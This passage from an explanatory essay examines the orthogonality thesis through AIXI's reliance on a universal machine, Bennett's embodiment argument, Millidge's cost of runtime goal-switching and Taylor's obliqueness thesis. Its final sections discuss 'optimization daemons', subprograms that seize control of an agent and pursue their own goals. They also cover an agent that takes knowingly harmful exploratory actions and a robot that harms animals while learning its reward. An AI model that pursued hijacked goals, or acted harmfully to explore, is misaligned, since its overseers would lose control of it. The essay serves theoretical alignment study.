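2. Define an environment, ν, that produces the same percepts as the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, every later reward is 0.
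3. Form a new mixture that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, or 0.005. It contains every hypothesis in ξ, so it is also universal.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so experience never changes their relative weights. ν keeps about 99 per cent of the total.
5. Departing from π can bring a reward only if ν is wrong, so it is worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

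A designer can choose a universal machine that brings AIXI's expected reward in every environment as close as desired to that of any given computable policy. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the designer can choose a machine that makes it follow any given policy exactly.

This doesn't contradict the proof that no program is AIXI. The environment in that proof gives no reward to an agent that follows π, so AIXI's expected reward eventually falls below ε and it stops following π. But the dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a mediocre policy forever. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI then averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2.

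Another bad machine makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two actions, Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose programs all begin with m extra bits, one for each step. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action at its step. In the earlier toy case, going left was worth 0.30 at the first step and going right was worth 0.25. If the machine swaps them half the time, each is worth 0.275. The same happens at every step, so every policy is optimal.

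The indifferent machine is plainly artificial because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, but the dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. We might require that an acceptable machine and some ordinary reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. The dogmatic machine can pass this test. With ε = 0.01, it can imitate the ordinary machine using only 7 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, π and ε, and the description of π is short if π is "always go left". The test also requires someone to choose the reference machine, which is the original problem.

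### What remains of the claim that AIXI is best

In his argument for orthogonality, Armstrong says that AIXI is more successful than any other agent "up to a finite constant". Such a constant exists for prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that none exists for action.

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward across all of AIXI's environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure, but with a different machine its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure, for example by giving 99 per cent of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Under another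 choice of measure, a policy that does nothing gets almost the highest score.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. If a rival acts differently from a given policy at some point, some environment gives full reward to an agent that acts like the given policy at that point and none to one that acts like the rival.

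AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior, which is the sense of "best" that Genewein and colleagues use. They note that researchers often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, but think it may matter in practice. They suggest that training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible might remedy this.

Extra exploration can also remedy this. BayesExp, which sometimes explores for information, has an average shortfall that tends to zero whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also make its average shortfall tend to zero by entering a trap, where it easily finds the best available policy but earns very little reward. Leike and Hutter therefore leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

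### Is the universal machine a body with goals of its own?

Bennett (2023) uses AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal machine to argue directly against the orthogonality thesis. He calls the separation of software from hardware "computational dualism", a modern version of the separation of mind from body. He argues that we can't make objective claims about a system's performance while we treat its software as a disembodied mind.

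Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, extends this to goals. The universal machine that interprets AIXI determines everything it does, so the machine is a kind of body. Changing the machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. Bennett says the same is true of all agents, so intelligence depends on the body. He also argues that every body favours some goals over others. If both claims hold, intelligence and goals are not independent.

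A variation on the dogmatic prior shows how a universal machine could favour a goal. Suppose the machine gives 99 per cent of its weight to a world where a screen turns red forever if the agent ever departs from the policy π. An agent that wants a blue screen follows π and never finds out whether departing would turn the screen red. An agent that wants a red screen departs at once. If the screen does not stay red, the agent discovers that it is in a different world and can start learning how the screen works. The two agents have the same prior, but the one that wants red is much better off.

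This bias doesn't exclude the goal of a blue screen. Another universal machine reverses the colours, and a designer who wants a capable blue-seeking agent can choose that machine or a neutral one. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis requires only one suitable agent for each goal, and the machine is part of the agent's design. Bennett himself says that any policy can be optimal with the right body, which helps defenders of the weak form more than it hurts them.

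The comparison with a body is also imperfect. No machine runs AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. The universal machine in its definition only sets the starting weights of the hypotheses, much like initial beliefs. The comparison works better for a real program, whose text may do something entirely different on another computer. But an engineer can translate the program so that it behaves the same there, though the translation may be longer or slower.

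The argument counts against the idea that an agent has a single level of intelligence that means the same thing for every body and goal. Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as separate axes suggests such a level, but the Legg–Hutter measure can't provide one without a choice of universal machine.

Bennett claims to refute the "strong orthogonality thesis" in the first version of the abstract, and drops "strong" in the second. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is a different claim, which compares an agent that wants paperclips with one that makes them for payment. A prior that makes both agents wrong about how to produce paperclips gives neither an advantage. Bennett's argument therefore supports the conclusion that some bodies make some goals harder to achieve, but not that any goal lacks a capable agent.

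### The advantage of simple reward rules

Standard AIXI is biased even on an ordinary machine, because it initially gives simpler reward rules more weight. A rule that takes 30 more bits to describe than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for every box it stacks, unless the box contains a live animal. Until the robot stacks a box with an animal inside, the simpler rule "every box counts" fits the evidence equally well, and the robot acts almost as if that rule were true. One missing reward then rules out the simpler rule, however much weight it had, but if stacking the box kills the animal, the robot learns the exception too late to save it.

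The bias therefore makes complicated goals harder to learn but does not exclude any reward rule that belongs to one of AIXI's environments. The bias also depends on the machine. If a machine has a built-in command that excludes boxes with animals, the more complicated rule may have the shorter program. A designer who writes a utility function into the formula avoids this bias, but the choice of machine still affects the agent's predictions.

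### The cost of being ready for any goal

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it loses nothing by keeping its goal separate from its predictions and planning. Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that this separation may require a lot of computation in real agents. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that we can build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that one AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. His argument concerns the runtime version.

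An agent is fully separable if it has a world model that predicts consequences, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that searches for the best plan. An engineer can replace any of these parts without changing the others. But modern reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, often trains a policy that maps situations directly to actions, and a good policy for one reward function may be terrible for another.

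Suppose a robot learns to find cheese in a maze. It could keep a full map and search it before every move, but planning 20 turns ahead with two choices at each turn means comparing about a million routes. Or it could remember which way to turn at each junction, which takes almost no computation. If we then ask it to find water, a robot with the map needs only the water's location, while a robot that memorized turns has to learn almost from scratch. The second robot may never have noticed the water, because water didn't affect its reward.

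Millidge calls this a trade-off between specialisation and generality. A fully general agent must keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. He therefore doesn't expect full separation to be the default or consider it the ideal. How steep the trade-off is at near-human levels of ability may determine whether we get a few general AIs or a very large number of specialised ones.

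Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns design, since it says only that intelligence and goals need not go together. Millidge agreed that "orthogonality" might be the wrong name for his subject and suggested "well factoredness". One reader added that large models trained on human text may have a limited kind of runtime orthogonality, because they can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data.

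Legg's result that broad predictors need long programs supports the same conclusion, even with unlimited computing time. But the resources an agent needs to be general are separate from those it needs to pursue any particular goal. A specialised paperclip-making agent need not use more resources than a specialised agent that cures diseases. Millidge's argument weakens the inference that efficient agents have replaceable goals because AIXI does, but it doesn't rule out any goal.

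Yudkowsky argues that an AI that cares only about paperclips can be very intelligent without being curious about electromagnetism. If research will lead to more paperclips later, an agent that estimates this as well as we do will do the research. But the estimate takes computation, which an agent that finds discovery rewarding in itself can skip. That saving could matter a good deal for a weak agent and perhaps very little for a strong one.

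### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, goes further than Millidge. Her obliqueness thesis says that agents in general don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with thought, and values, which stay the same. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, so she rejects the strong form of orthogonality, but she also rejects the "diagonal" view that all agents' final goals converge as they become more intelligent. She doesn't regard the arguments on any side as mathematically rigorous, so she offers several informal ones.

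One argument is that the preferences of strong agents should look different from those of weak ones. Maximising expected utility exactly in a complex world takes far too much computation, so a weak agent will have inconsistent preferences. A strong agent has reason to remove the inconsistencies, because others can exploit them. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the item it started with.

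This is a problem for the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, but less so for Armstrong's narrower thesis, which concerns only highly intelligent agents. Consistency also doesn't determine what the goal is, since an agent can want paperclips as consistently as staples. Taylor accepts this and thinks something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible.

Another argument is that we can exchange beliefs for values without changing what an agent does. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely:

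| | Utility if it rains | Utility if dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 6 | 3 |

A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. Its expected utilities are 3.33 and 2, each two thirds of the first agent's. The same ratio would hold for any other action, so the two agents always choose alike. Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, including an agent's starting assumptions, we should expect it to affect values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that behaviour doesn't reveal a unique division into beliefs and values, but a designer who writes the two parts separately still knows how they are divided.

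Taylor's argument from logical induction concerns agents uncertain about mathematics. If such an agent represents its utility as an unknown number in its logical system, as in Demski's proposal, its estimate of that number changes as it reasons. For a statement that no proof can settle, the estimate converges, but different logical inductors can converge to different values. The estimate is therefore neither fixed like a value nor, like some beliefs, something all good reasoners will eventually agree on.

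Defenders can reply that the goal stays the same while the agent's estimate of how to achieve it changes, as when a paperclip maker discovers a better alloy. If the goal depends on a question that no proof can settle, the difficulty comes from the goal. This reply is less convincing when the unsettled question is about what the goal means, such as whether some strange object counts as a paperclip.

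Taylor makes this point about Yudkowsky's example, in which aliens pay a person for paperclips. As the person learns more, they will revise their opinion of what the aliens would accept, so their behaviour will change with their intelligence. She also thinks intelligent agents tend to adopt more symmetrical and mathematically natural values, and that paperclips may seem a less natural category to an agent with a much better theory of physics.

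She also restates the strong form as a claim about program length, that an agent's program should be about as long as the code for its general intelligence plus a description of its goal, plus a constant. Goals that reuse the agent's own code violate this. For example, an agent with a built-in library for detecting symmetry can state the goal "make symmetrical patterns" in a few bits, while "make paperclips" might take thousands.

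But this shows only that some goals allow an agent shorter than a general planner plus a description of the goal. If the planner accepts any goal description, no goal requires an agent longer than that. The paperclip agent needs the full length but no more, so the example doesn't show that it faces any difficulty beyond its goal's own. The differences in length would still matter for forecasting, because a search that favours short programs would find the shorter agents more often.

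A limit on program length also doesn't limit running time. The general planner that guarantees the length limit is the kind of agent Millidge thinks takes a lot of computation to run. A fast agent would need a policy specialised for its goal, and none of these arguments shows whether equally good specialised policies need the same amount of computation for every goal. Taylor thinks they probably don't. She roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, almost "diagonal", though she admits it is unclear what quantity she is guessing.

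### The cost of keeping a goal

The goal might also be hard to keep. Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent will protect its goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders. This argument applies to changes that an agent considers. Taylor worries about changes that come from inside the agent. A large search over possible programs might find one that plans for itself, pursues its own goal and gains influence over the whole system. She calls such a program an optimization daemon.

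In *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor argues that even the most efficient agents will have to spend resources on preventing takeover by daemons, much as animals spend resources on preventing cancer. The comparison offers some support for orthogonality. A cancer that took over a whale would have to find food and suppress its own cancers, so cancer doesn't put whales at a special disadvantage. Similarly, a daemon that took over an agent would have to devote the same resources to defending against daemons as the agent it replaced.

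The extra resources needed could still grow with the size of the agent. Taylor imagines a world in which each level of society, from nations and cities down to the parts of cells, uses 10 per cent more resources for security. If these increases compound, an agent with 7 levels needs about 1.95 times the resources it otherwise would, and one with 20 levels needs about 6.7 times.

Christiano replied that orthogonality would probably fail if the overhead of the defences kept growing with complexity. Agents that accepted being taken over by their own daemons, and on average gained as much by taking over others as they lost, would avoid this overhead and outcompete the rest. They would pursue a compromise among the values that efficient daemons tend to have, whatever the agents' designers intended. He considered this the most likely way for the thesis to fail. Another commenter doubted that well-designed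 minds would develop sophisticated daemons at all, since the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

Whether such costs refute orthogonality depends on how much inefficiency the thesis allows. In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano called 99 per cent confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy" if it covers efficiency. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser can be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which efficiency must approach 100 per cent as agents become more sophisticated. Some hypothetical costs show how much the tests differ:

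| Extra cost of keeping the goal | At least 50% efficient? | At least 95% efficient? | Approaches 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount, however large the agent | Yes, if the agent is large | Yes, if the agent is large | Yes |
| 3 per cent | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 per cent | Yes | No | No |
| 10 per cent per level, compounding | Only up to 7 levels | No | No |

In every row, an agent with the goal exists. Christiano would call the thesis "very likely" if it required only 50 per cent efficiency, though he still thought 99 per cent confidence was much too high.

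Christiano reportedly worries that some tractable goals can't stay stable at all. This is stronger than a claim that some goals take more resources to pursue, because no lasting agent would have a goal that can't stay stable. But Yudkowsky says this instability is not Christiano's main expectation, and neither offers a proof.

Christiano thought that if orthogonality failed, it would be much more likely to fail for "human values" than for paperclips. He expected most plausible failures to be bad news, since they could prevent people from building capable AIs that share human values. But even if more complex goals are harder to defend, he thought the added difficulty was quite unlikely to be large enough today to create a problem we couldn't recover from.
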